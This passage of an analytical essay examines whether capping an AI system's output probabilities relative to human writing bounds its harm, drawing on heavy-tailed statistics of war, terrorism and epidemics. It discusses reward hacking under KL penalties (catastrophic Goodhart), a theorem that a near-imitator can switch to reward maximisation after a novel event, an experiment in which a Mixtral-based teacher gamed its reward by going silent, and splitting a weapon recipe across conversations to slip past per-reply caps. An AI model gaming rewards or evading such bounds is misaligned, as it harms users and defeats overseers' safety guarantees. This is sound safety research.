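The solution is to set one budget for the whole text and let the tokens share it. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to stop language models from copying books. It combines a "risky" model, which may have memorised copyrighted text, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the system mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the risky model as the current allowance permits. Where the models agree, it uses little of the budget and leaves the rest for later tokens. The total used never exceeds the budget. In tests with six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75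 per cent of the gap in measured copying between the risky model and the safe one, while keeping the text nearly as fluent and factual as the risky model's.

He and colleagues also deal with dangerous prompts. Before writing anything, the system measures how much more predictable the prompt is to the risky model than to the safe one, averages the largest differences, and subtracts the result from the budget. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, little of the budget remains, so the system at first relies almost entirely on the safe model.

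This works for copying because the two models assign very different probabilities to a memorised passage. They might assign similar probabilities to a request for a poison recipe in ordinary words, so the system would subtract almost nothing. The safe model would also need to be safe with respect to dangerous knowledge, and limiting its training data to openly licensed text excludes recent novels but not chemistry.

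### Why a KL budget is not a cap

The main version of this system measures its budget in KL divergence, as most work on training language models does. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), researchers typically measure progress by how much reward a model gains for a fixed KL budget, where reward is a score for how well the output matches people's preferences. The budget is a proxy for how much of the original model's general ability survives training. KL divergence is an average, which is a reasonable way to measure that.

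KL divergence is the average of log(s(x)/p(x)) over the texts the system writes. Capping the ratio at M limits the KL divergence to log M, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. But a small KL divergence still allows the ratio to be enormous for a few texts.

Suppose that people write a certain dangerous text once in a billion times, and a system writes it once in a thousand times. All other texts keep their relative probabilities. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the *nat*, the KL divergence has two parts:

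0.001 · ln(1,000,000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.013 nats

The text is a million times as likely as before, and this increase uses 0.013 nats of the bound. A cap on the probability ratio with the same logarithm would be about 1.013, so the text's probability could rise by at most 1.3 per cent. A bound of one nat would let the same text make up about 6 per cent of the system's output.

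Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this weakness formally in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution and a finite average, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, another distribution stays within the budget and has an average above the target. They count a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve, which includes power laws and many distributions with lighter tails.

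The proof takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Values above the threshold then contribute at least c to the average. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises, while the contribution to the average stays at c or more, however large c is.

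For example, if harm is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x² (a power law with tail index α = 2), its average is 2. Harms above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 brings the average to about 202, with a KL divergence of only 0.0017 nats. Raising the probability of harms above a billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in ten million gives the same average with an even smaller divergence, about 0.0000024 nats. The largest ratio of new to original probability is 100 million in the first case and 100 billion in the second. If that ratio were capped at 10, the average could not exceed 20.

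The theorem's conclusion does not hold if the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case a bounded KL divergence keeps the average bounded, and that the average approaches its original value as the divergence goes to zero.

The theorem was developed for reward models. A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want, so its score is the true value of a text plus an error. If the errors have a heavy tail, a system can earn an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than that model. This is called *catastrophic Goodhart*. Applying the theorem to harm is an inference, but a small one, because the mathematics holds for any heavy-tailed quantity. If the harm of human writing is heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense, then for any KL limit there are systems within it whose expected harm is arbitrarily high. If harm has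 a maximum, expected harm cannot exceed it, but that may not be reassuring if the maximum is the death of everyone.

The theorem shows that such systems exist, but not that training would produce one. Training increases the reward, and it would make rare harms more likely only if they increased the reward. Even for reward, Kwa and colleagues describe the low-KL systems as only one family of high scorers, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

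They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence they found was so improbable that a system producing it 1 per cent of the time would use more than 13 nats to raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Since there are more than 10 to the power of 2,000 possible sequences, the search couldn't rule out heavier tails.

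These results are mildly reassuring about reward hacking, but we can infer little from them about harm. A reward model scores a text, whereas harm depends on what readers do with it, so harm can have a heavy tail even when the score has a light one. Putting an upper limit on the score works for reward, but it would not prevent the harm itself. Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading program with such a score would have no incentive to take account of huge losses.

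Another of their theorems covers a system that picks at random among texts whose score exceeds a threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. If the error in the score has a sufficiently heavy tail and is independent of a text's true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to that of a random draw. The highest-scoring texts are then mostly those with the largest errors. In this case the trade-off is worse than Jermyn described, because as q shrinks, the cap loosens and the quantilizer ends up no more useful than a random draw.

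*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty between KL divergence and the ratio cap. This penalty, *Rényi divergence*, has an adjustable order. It approaches KL divergence as the order approaches 1, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. As the order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it caps the ratio. Raising the probability of dangerous text from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives a divergence of 0.013 nats at order 1, about 6.9 nats at order 2 and 13.8 nats at infinite order.

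Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi penalty keeps the expected reward finite for a class of heavy tails where a KL penalty can fail to do so. In their experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties of higher order inflated the tail less and kept the reward closer to the true reward. They also show that, for these tails, the expected reward of best-of-n selection grows slowly with n. For one typical tail in the class, going from a thousand draws to a million roughly quadruples their bound on the reward, while the ratio cap becomes a thousand times looser.

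However, their class leaves out power laws, whose tails shrink more slowly than any it contains. For power laws, Hölder's inequality shows which orders still give a guarantee. A limit at order 2 bounds the expected harm only if the average of the squared harm is finite, which requires a tail index above 2. A limit at infinite order requires only that the average harm be finite, so any tail index above 1 is enough.

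## Does a multiple of expected human harm mean anything when rare catastrophes dominate it?

The ratio bound covers every non-negative harm function, including one that sets h(x) to the probability that text x leads to a catastrophe. Under a cap of M, a system therefore causes catastrophes at most M times as often per text as people do. The bound still holds when harm is heavy-tailed, but it can be nearly uninformative. For instance, if the average harm of human writing is infinite, the bound allows the system's average to be infinite too.

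Even with a finite average, the same bound can describe very different risks. Two worlds can have the same baseline harm of 1 unit per text. In an even world, every text does 1 unit. In a disaster world, one text in a billion does a billion units, and the others do none. With a cap of 100, the ratio bound allows an expected harm of 100 units per text in both worlds. But in the even world, no system can do more than 1 unit per text, because no text is worse than any other. In the disaster world, a system can reach the full 100 units by writing the disastrous text once in ten million times instead of once in a billion.

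Testing would be unlikely to reveal this. If testers in the disaster world read a million texts from that system, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no harm.

### How much harm can selection add?

If we know the harm function, we can work out the worst that a capped system can do. In the worst case, the most harmful text gets M times its base probability, as does the next most harmful, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. These texts have a total probability of 1/M under the base distribution, so the worst system draws from the worst 1/M of human writing. No capped system can do more harm, because any change the cap allows would move probability to texts that are no more harmful.

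The expected harm of this system is the *worst-fraction average* of the base distribution, meaning the average harm within the worst fraction of cases, here 1/M. In finance the same quantity goes by the name of conditional value at risk, or CVaR. This gives a tighter bound than before:

system's expected harm ≤ CVaR(p, 1/M) ≤ M · baseline harm

The worst system is a quantilizer that uses harm as its score. The more concentrated the baseline harm is, the further this system can exceed it. A cap of 100 allows at most 50 times the baseline harm if the worst 1 per cent of texts account for half of that harm, and 100 times if they account for all of it. In the earlier example about investing, exactly a tenth of the replies were harmful, so a cap of 10 allowed ten times the baseline harm.

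Unlike the simple version, the tighter bound requires knowing which texts are harmful, because it uses the worst-fraction average.

### Calculations for a power-law tail

The simplest power law is the *Pareto distribution*, in which harm is always at least m and exceeds x with probability (m/x)^α. The results below are calculations from this formula, not measurements of any real harm.

For a tail index α above 1, the average is αm/(α−1). The worst fraction f of cases starts at a harm of m·f^(−1/α), because harm exceeds that level with probability f. The cases above any such threshold again follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, and with the threshold as the new minimum. Their average is therefore

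α/(α−1) · m · f^(−1/α) = f^(−1/α) · baseline harm

The most harmful fraction f of cases supplies a share f^(1−1/α) of the baseline harm. Setting f to 1/M shows that a system under a cap of M can raise expected harm by a factor of at most M^(1/α).

| Tail index α | Share of harm from the worst 1% | Largest increase, cap of 10 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
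| 2 | 10% | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 8.1 | 66 | 534 |

The simple bound overstates the danger under a cap of 100 by a factor of more than 20 when α = 3, but by a factor of only about 1.5 when α = 1.1.

The formula agrees with a familiar rule about wealth. In *The Law of Large Numbers in the Real World*, Taleb notes that if a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, α is about 1.16, and the top 1 per cent own about 53 per cent. He and Raphael Douady show that shares calculated from samples tend to be too low, and suggest that the true figure in Pareto's case was nearer 70 per cent. An estimate of how much harm selection can add would also tend to be too low.

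At an α of 1 or below, the mean is infinite unless harm has a ceiling. If α is 0.5 and harm ranges from 1 death to 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the median is about 4 deaths and the mean about 89,000. Only about one case in 300 exceeds the mean. About one case in 10,000 causes more than 80 million deaths, and these cases account for 90 per cent of the mean.

The ceiling determines this mean. Lowering it to 80 million deaths would cut the mean to about 8,900, although the median would stay at about 4. If we keep the ceiling at 8 billion but count every larger case as exactly 8 billion deaths instead of leaving it out, the mean doubles to about 179,000. With the original figures, a cap of 100 would allow a mean of about 8.9 million deaths, 99.9 times the baseline. Almost all of this "hundred times human harm" would come from events near the ceiling.

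### Tails of terrorism, war and disease

Several papers have examined whether real harms have tails like this. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) estimates the tail for terrorist attacks, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates it for wars between states. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers two thousand years of wars and mass killings. Cirillo and Taleb later studied epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), but *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyses the same epidemics and disputes their conclusion.

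These works use different conventions. Clauset and his co-authors give the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, while Cirillo and Taleb give 1/α. Converted to α, the estimates are:

| Harm | Source | Cases in the fitted tail | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | Clauset and colleagues | 547 attacks, at least 12 deaths each | 1.38 |
| Deaths and injuries in chemical or biological attacks | Clauset and colleagues | 19 attacks | 0.5 |
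| Battle deaths in wars between states | Clauset | 51 wars, at least 7,061 deaths each | 0.53 |
| Deaths in wars and mass killings | Cirillo and Taleb | 331 conflicts, over 25,000 deaths each | 0.67 |
| Deaths in epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | 25 epidemics, over about 200,000 deaths each | 0.62 |
| Deaths in epidemics | Corral | 43 epidemics, over about 33,000 deaths each | 0.34 |

Terrorism has the lightest tail. At an α of 1.38, the average is finite, and a cap of 100 would allow about a 28-fold increase if the whole distribution were Pareto. The estimate for chemical and biological attacks, which are closest to the worry about weapons instructions, would be much more alarming. But it is based on only 19 cases, and Clauset and colleagues warn that the database overstates the casualties of the largest one, the sarin attack in Tokyo.

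Even the shape of the tail for terrorism is uncertain. Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal distribution, whose tail is lighter than any power law's. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, later examined 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and found that the data couldn't distinguish between a power law, a log-normal and a third heavy-tailed distribution. Using all three, they estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack in that period as deadly as that of 11 September 2001, so the attack was not a statistical outlier. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in their *Rejoinder* to comments on the paper, add that theory gives little reason to favour one tail over another without an explanation of what produces large attacks.

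Their forecasts for another attack of this size in 2012–2021 ranged from 4 to 94 per cent. A published *Discussion* (2014) of the paper explains that most of this range came from uncertainty about how many attacks there would be. Expected harm also depends on that number, so knowing the tail well is not enough to estimate it.

For wars, both estimates of α are well below 1, so the average would be infinite if the population were infinite. Clauset illustrates such distributions with height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people, and then one person who changed the average completely.

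Cirillo and Taleb account for the finite population by transforming the death tolls, which hardly changes small tolls but stretches those near the world's population towards infinity. They fit a power law to the transformed tolls, then reverse the transformation and calculate what they call the *shadow mean*. This average includes possible events larger than any in the record but none larger than the population.

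They scaled past conflicts up to the population of 2015 and looked at those with more than 145,000 scaled deaths. The average in the record was 17.7 million deaths, while the shadow mean was about twice as high, at 36.9 million. Raising the assumed population from 7.2 to 9 billion raises the shadow mean to 40.4 million. The estimate of average harm thus depends on a ceiling, the total population, that no conflict has come near (the worst killed about 19 per cent of the people then alive). Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) accordingly treats the tail index as easier to estimate reliably from such records than the mean.

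Clauset objects to scaling deaths by population because it assumes that more people in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. But the heavy tail doesn't depend on scaling, since his own estimate and Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 0.67 both use unscaled battle deaths.

The record also shows that a quiet period is weak evidence of a lower risk. Between 1823 and 1939, 19 wars each killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Only five did between 1940 and 2003, and some scholars conclude that large wars have become less likely. But when Clauset simulated histories with a constant risk of war, 62 per cent had a post-war period at least as peaceful as the real one. The peace would have to last about another hundred years to be strong evidence that the risk has fallen. Similarly, if the harm from writing had a comparable tail, we could learn little about its baseline from decades in which nobody's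 writing led to a catastrophe.

Researchers disagree about whether the average death toll of epidemics would be finite even without a ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million, or 7 million with their correction. Corral found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, fits the same data equally well. When he simulated log-normal epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb's tests couldn't distinguish them from the real ones. He also points out that the record is badly incomplete. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000.

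Corral is right that the data don't establish a power law, but his log-normal alternative gives little reassurance to anyone relying on a ratio cap. If we truncate his distribution at 8 billion deaths, the worst 1 per cent of epidemics still account for about 74 per cent of the average death toll. If the harm of texts followed that distribution, a ratio cap of 100 would allow expected harm to increase about 74-fold.

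### From deaths per event to harm per text

None of these datasets isolates harm caused by text. Propaganda may contribute to a war, but so do armies, borders and harvests, and nobody has divided the deaths among them. Most epidemics had nothing to do with writing. The datasets are evidence that death tolls can have very heavy tails, but they don't give a tail index for harm from text.

Harm can also be heavy-tailed across events without being heavy-tailed across texts. Since h(x) is an average over occasions, a text that causes a disaster by pure luck can still have a low h(x). Suppose every text had the same one-in-a-billion chance of setting off a disaster worth a billion units. The disasters would be as extreme as in the disaster world, but every text would have an expected harm of 1 unit, as in the even world, so selection could not increase expected harm. Heavy-tailed events allow selection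 to increase it only if some texts are much more likely than others to cause them. Weapons instructions are surely more likely to do so than egg recipes, but a database of wars can't show how much more likely.

The Pareto formula has the opposite fault. It assumes that every text does some harm, but most texts do practically none. If one text in a thousand is a scam and every scam costs its victim the same amount, the harm has no heavy tail. The worst thousandth of texts still accounts for all of it, so any cap M up to 1,000 allows the full M-fold increase.

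Rarity is therefore enough to make the simple bound exact, and even ordinary fraud could be rare enough. The special problem with heavy tails is that they make the baseline hard to estimate. If all scams were the same size, a moderately large sample would give a good estimate, and a designer could decide whether ten times that figure is acceptable. With a tail index of 0.5, the same sample would probably miss the events that account for most of the average.

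### When benefits and harms cancel

A designer can't avoid the problem of rare disasters by measuring the *net* effect of human writing, even though people's texts also lead to cures and peace treaties and their average effect may well be good. As discussed earlier, hidden benefits weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. Carey also proves a more general result that rules out nearly every other system.

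He calls human demonstrations *k-adequate* if their average hidden effect (the part the designer's score leaves out) is no worse than −k. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation still loses at most k on average, because its average hidden effect is the same as people's. For any other system, however close to imitation, the possible loss is unlimited.

The proof relies on probabilities adding up to 1, so a system that differs from people at all must make some text more likely than they do and some other text less likely. We assign a harm to the first text and a benefit to the second, sized so that they cancel in expectation when people write. The demonstrations are then k-adequate even for k = 0. But the system produces the harm more often and the benefit less often, so it causes a net loss in expectation. We can make this loss as large as we like by scaling up both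 effects together.

Suppose one answer in a million to biology questions leads to a vaccine that saves a million lives, and one in a million leads to an outbreak that kills a million people. The net effect of human answers is zero. A system that makes the first answer half as likely and the second twice as likely stays within a cap of 2. On average, it saves half a life and causes two deaths per answer, for a net loss of 1.5 lives. If the vaccine saved a billion lives and the outbreak killed a billion people, the net effect of human answers would still be zero, but the system's net loss would be 1,500 lives per answer.

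Assuming a limit on the effects helps less than one might hope. Suppose that no hidden benefit can exceed 8 billion lives saved. By Carey's formula, a quantilizer with q = 0.99, which discards only the bottom 1 per cent of human texts, could still have an expected loss about 81 million lives larger than if there were no hidden benefits. If only the losses have a limit c, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than both imitation, which loses at most k, and pure optimisation, which loses at most c. When c is the death of everyone, imitation has the best guarantee.

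Counting harm alone, without subtracting benefits, restores the ratio bound. In the biology example, the baseline harm is then one death per answer, and the system's two deaths are within the cap. But the designer now has to estimate gross harm, which is harder. We ordinarily trust human writing because people write more or less freely and society mostly benefits, which is evidence about the net effect. Gross harm could still be very large, offset by benefits that a system might not reproduce.

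### Should the bound limit something other than expected harm?

Designers could keep the ratio cap but apply it to a quantity that depends less on the extremes. The simplest change is to put a ceiling on h, which guarantees a finite average. Deaths already have such a ceiling, and the example with α = 0.5 shows how little it helps. Lowering the ceiling from 8 billion to 80 million deaths would make the measured baseline ten times smaller without making anyone safer, and a ratio cap of 100 would still allow about a 99-fold increase. The bound would also count the death of 80 million people the same as the death of everyone.

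A bound on the probability of catastrophe needs no average, so it works even when the average is infinite. It does need a threshold, and a limit on events with more than a million deaths makes no distinction between a million and 8 billion. Fortunately the designer doesn't have to choose just one. The cap limits the probability of exceeding every level of harm, all at once:

P(system's harm above x) ≤ M · P(human harm above x), for every x

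These inequalities are more informative than the bound on expected harm, which follows from adding them up over all levels. They also let us convert a multiple of probability into a multiple of harm. For a Pareto tail, raising every probability by a factor of M has the same effect as multiplying every harm by M^(1/α), until the probabilities reach 1 or the harms reach a ceiling. With a cap of 100 and the tail index of 0.67 that Cirillo and Taleb found for wars, making harms 100 times as likely is equivalent to making them about 1,000 times as large. If human writing caused more than 1,000 deaths with some small probability, the system could cause more than a million with the same probability.

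A designer who worries about bad cases could also bound the worst-fraction average of the system itself. Consider the worst fraction β of its output. Restricting attention to these cases raises the probability of each text by a factor of at most 1/β, and the system has already raised it by at most M. Relative to the base distribution, each text is therefore at most M/β times as probable, and the tight bound applies with M/β in place of M:

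CVaR(s, β) ≤ CVaR(p, β/M)

The average harm in the system's worst fraction β is no greater than the average harm in the worst β/M of human writing. If the cap M is 100, for example, the system's worst 1 per cent is on average no worse than people's worst one in 10,000. For a Pareto tail with α = 2, people's worst 1 per cent averages 10 times the baseline harm, and the system's worst 1 per cent could average 100 times the baseline.

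This version describes bad cases better than the bound on expected harm does, but it has the same problem with the tail. If the average is infinite, so is the average over any worst fraction of cases. If it is finite, the designer needs to estimate human harm even further into the tail, where there are fewer cases. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the average above a threshold for wars, and they note that risk managers call this quantity expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. The historical record understated it by about half.

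Expected harm is still a useful measure because it gives every death the same weight, whether one person dies or a billion do. The expected harms of separate texts can also be added even if the harms are connected, for instance because two texts contribute to the same war. A measure of the typical case, such as the median, would be much worse. In the example with α = 0.5, the median is 4 deaths, which doesn't reflect the rare catastrophes that account for nearly all the harm.

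Cirillo and Taleb nevertheless warn against basing precautions on expected averages. They point to the Netherlands, where engineers set the height of the dykes by studying the highest sea levels, not the average. Much of their criticism concerns averages taken directly from samples or from epidemic models, and they are willing to calculate an average themselves after correcting for the tail. The warning has more force for disasters that nobody survives. People usually trust an average because gains and losses even out over many repetitions, which cannot happen after an extinction.

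The designer could respond by giving extinction a much larger h than 8 billion separate deaths. The ratio bound would still hold, but the baseline would depend even more heavily on one probability that nobody has measured. For extinction, it seems clearer to bound that probability directly. If human writing led to extinction at most once in 10^18 texts, a cap of 100 would guarantee at most once in 10^16. The designer would still need evidence for the human figure, and couldn't tell from a historical record without extinctions whether it is one in 10^18 or one in 10^14.

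## Does the human baseline still hold when a machine does the writing?

Even a reliable figure for the harm of human writing would cover only texts that people wrote, and the speed, quantity and reasons for caution all change when a machine does the writing.

### Errors in the model of people

In practice, the base distribution is a language model trained to predict human text, so a capped system inherits the model's errors. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual way of training models gives little assurance that these errors are small.

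They start with an example in which a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model of that person takes it one time in 200, and so does a system that copies the model. The KL divergence of the system from the model is zero, because they behave identically. The KL divergence of the person from the model is only about 0.005 nats, so the model is excellent by the standard used in training. But the KL divergence of the system from the person is infinite, because the system sometimes does what the person never does. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that guarantees that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other.

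Ratio caps do combine predictably, by multiplying. If the model is at most K times as likely as people to write any text, a cap of M relative to the model is a cap of M·K relative to people. But ordinary training doesn't limit K, because it penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to texts that people write, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to texts that people never write, as in the example, where K is infinite.

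More training data may not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave. Each additional bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and the imitator adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what people do.

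Suppose an event happens for the first time and a short program can describe it. The theorem shows that some way of acting then earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a small KL divergence of the imitator. That limit depends on the length of the programs that describe the event, the goal and a number related to the target reward, plus a constant, but not on how cautious the people in the training data were.

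The proof takes any program that predicts people and adds an instruction to stop imitating them and maximise the reward once the new event happens. If this takes 20 more bits, the altered program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so data from before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. Every program the imitator considers can be altered this way, so when the event happens, at least about a millionth of the imitator's total weight is on programs that maximise the reward. A system that switches to maximising then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. It can imitate people until the event happens and keep its KL budget for afterwards.

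More data helps only because the simplest events will already have happened, so new ones take longer to describe. This effect is extremely weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

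Although the theorem is about KL divergence, its proof also limits the ratio for every sequence of actions. In the 20-bit example, a system that always maximises the reward after the event would need a ratio cap of about a million. A cap of 10 over the system's lifetime would therefore prevent it from always maximising the reward, but it could still do so about once in 100,000 times, while people would never do it. A cap of 10 on each reply gives much less protection, because the caps multiply to a million after six replies.

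Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a system built on Mixtral played the teacher. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher's reward was the total of these ratings. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to Mixtral for a 256-token conversation.

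With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum rating. Silent turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. The first silences used up much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used very little more. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral above the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent of pairs and above the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence became no rarer with 10 nats and more common with 20, even though the budget per token had fallen.

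A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The AI teacher's behavior therefore probably diverged more from that of real people than from that of the model of people.

The experiment is limited evidence for the theorem. It used one task and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that their systems were too weak to test the theorem directly. The argument also assumes that behaviour with nearly maximal reward is simple to describe. The experiment doesn't support that assumption, because silence is simple for reasons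 other than its high reward.

A strict ratio cap would probably have prevented the silence. If constant silence uses the full 20 nats, plain Mixtral would produce it about once in 485 million conversations. Capping the ratio at 10 over the whole conversation would allow it at most about once in 48.5 million.

The designer can also use the model itself as the base distribution, rather than as a stand-in for people. The ratio bound relative to the model then holds whatever the model's errors. The designer can draw as many samples from the model as the budget allows, although finding its rarest outputs is still hard. But the long record of human writing is no longer direct evidence about the baseline. Cohen and colleagues prefer a different imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but they say nobody yet knows how to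 build a practical version.

### Billions of replies a day

The ratio bound applies to one text at a time. If people would write dangerous text once in a billion replies, a system capped at 10 times the human rate may write it as often as once in 100 million. At 2 billion replies a day, that allows an average of 20 dangerous replies a day.

ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, already writes more than that. By mid-2025 people sent it over 2.5 billion messages a day (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*), up from 1 billion in December 2024 (Digital Trends). OpenAI later announced a figure of more than 3 billion, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users (Reporter.gr, *OpenAI*). By September 2026 it had over a billion weekly users (TVN24, *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*). If each user sends as many messages as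 in 2025, ChatGPT now answers more than 4 billion a day. The true number may be higher, because people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*).

These figures leave out other companies' chatbots and requests from software. At its developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported that the service connecting other companies' programs to its models processes 6 billion tokens a minute. If a request and its reply take 1,000 tokens together, the service adds more than 8 billion replies a day.

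If a model writes 4 billion replies a day and the cap is 10, the human rate must be below about one in 15 trillion for the expected number of dangerous replies to be less than one a year.

If a system only replaces human writing, reply for reply, the volume stays the same and total harm rises by a factor of at most M. The extra risk comes from replies that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose people used to answer 10 million questions a day and a system now answers 2 billion similar ones. If M is 10, the cap allows up to 2,000 times as much total harm as before.

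Harm may also grow more slowly than the volume of text. A reader who has one copy of a poison recipe learns nothing from a second, and most additional readers do not want to poison anyone. This is a good reason to expect slower growth in harm from dangerous knowledge, but it applies less well to fraud, where each new message can reach a new victim.

### Many choices by one system

If the harms of separate replies add up, so do the bounds, and the expected harm of a thousand machine replies is at most M times that of a thousand human replies. This reasoning doesn't apply when harm depends on a combination of replies.

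For example, someone might ask about the five steps of a weapon recipe in five separate conversations. If people would reveal each step one time in 1,000, independently, they would reveal all five one time in 10^15. A system capped at 10 times the human probability for each reply could reveal each step one time in 100, and all five one time in 10^10. Each reply stays within the cap, but the system is 100,000 times as likely as people to reveal the complete recipe.

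The designer could put one cap on the whole series of replies, but that would leave the system hardly any freedom in each reply. If 2 billion replies share a cap of 10 equally, the system can raise the probability of each text by only about one part in a billion, so it would do little more than imitate people. This dilemma may add to the trouble quantilizers have in repeated games. MIRI reports that Taylor also found problems in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

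An extension of her work to sequences of decisions avoids the multiplication when harm is additive. It describes the world as a finite set of states, each with an unknown penalty for being in it. As before, the designer assumes a limit on the average penalty under human behaviour, here using fixed weights for earlier and later moments. The designer then divides the share of time the system spends in each state by the share people spend there. The largest ratio determines the system's worst possible average penalty, because the entire penalty could belong to that one state.

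If people spend 1 per cent of their time in some state and the system spends 5 per cent, that state can make the system's penalty five times as large as people's, however many decisions led there. The method subtracts a multiple of the largest such ratio from each behaviour's expected reward and chooses the behaviour with the highest result. A computer can find this behaviour in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so the method is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

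However, the method needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. It also assigns harm to states, so in the recipe example the state would have to record which steps the reader already knows. A list covering everything readers might have learned from earlier conversations would be unmanageably long.

Even when every reply stays within the cap, a single system can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose doctors get the dose of a certain drug wrong in one of every 1,000 answers. If 1,000 patients each ask a different doctor, and the doctors err independently, about one patient gets a wrong dose, and more than ten wrong doses are practically impossible. Suppose instead that a system draws one answer from the same distribution and, to save computing, gives that answer to everyone who asks. Each patient still has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a wrong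 dose, so the ratio for each reply is 1. But there is now a one in 1,000 chance that all the patients get a wrong dose.

Suppose 1,000 doctors each write one prescription and independently get the dose wrong with probability 10^−3, while a system that writes all 1,000 prescriptions has a 10^−3 chance of getting every dose wrong and otherwise makes no mistakes. The expected number of wrong doses is one in both cases, so the ratio bound holds as long as the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. It can fail if 1,000 poisonings on one day are worse than 1,000 spread over several years, for instance because the hospitals run out of the antidote. The probability that all the doctors make the mistake is 10^−3000, so the system makes this event 10^2997 times as likely.

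A fresh draw for each patient would solve this problem but wouldn't correct an error in the model of people, which affects every draw. Human writers are not independent either. A misprint in a standard textbook can mislead thousands of doctors, and some may keep using the old edition for years. A developer can correct a chatbot's answer for everyone at once if somebody notices the mistake.

### When the same text does more harm

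The proof of the ratio bound assumes that a text does the same harm whether a person or the system writes it. The human record, however, shows only how much harm texts do when people write them. If every text does at most c times as much harm when a machine writes it, the system's expected harm is at most c·M times the harm in the human record. If no finite c exists, the record gives no guarantee.

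People who might write harmful text often lack the skill or motivation, and others fear the police or damage to their reputations. The base distribution already reflects these obstacles to the extent that they make dangerous text rare. But they also limit what happens after someone has written a text. A chemist who explains one step of a recipe on a forum may stop replying because the questions become suspicious or because he is tired. The same explanation could do more harm if it comes from a machine that answers every further question within seconds.

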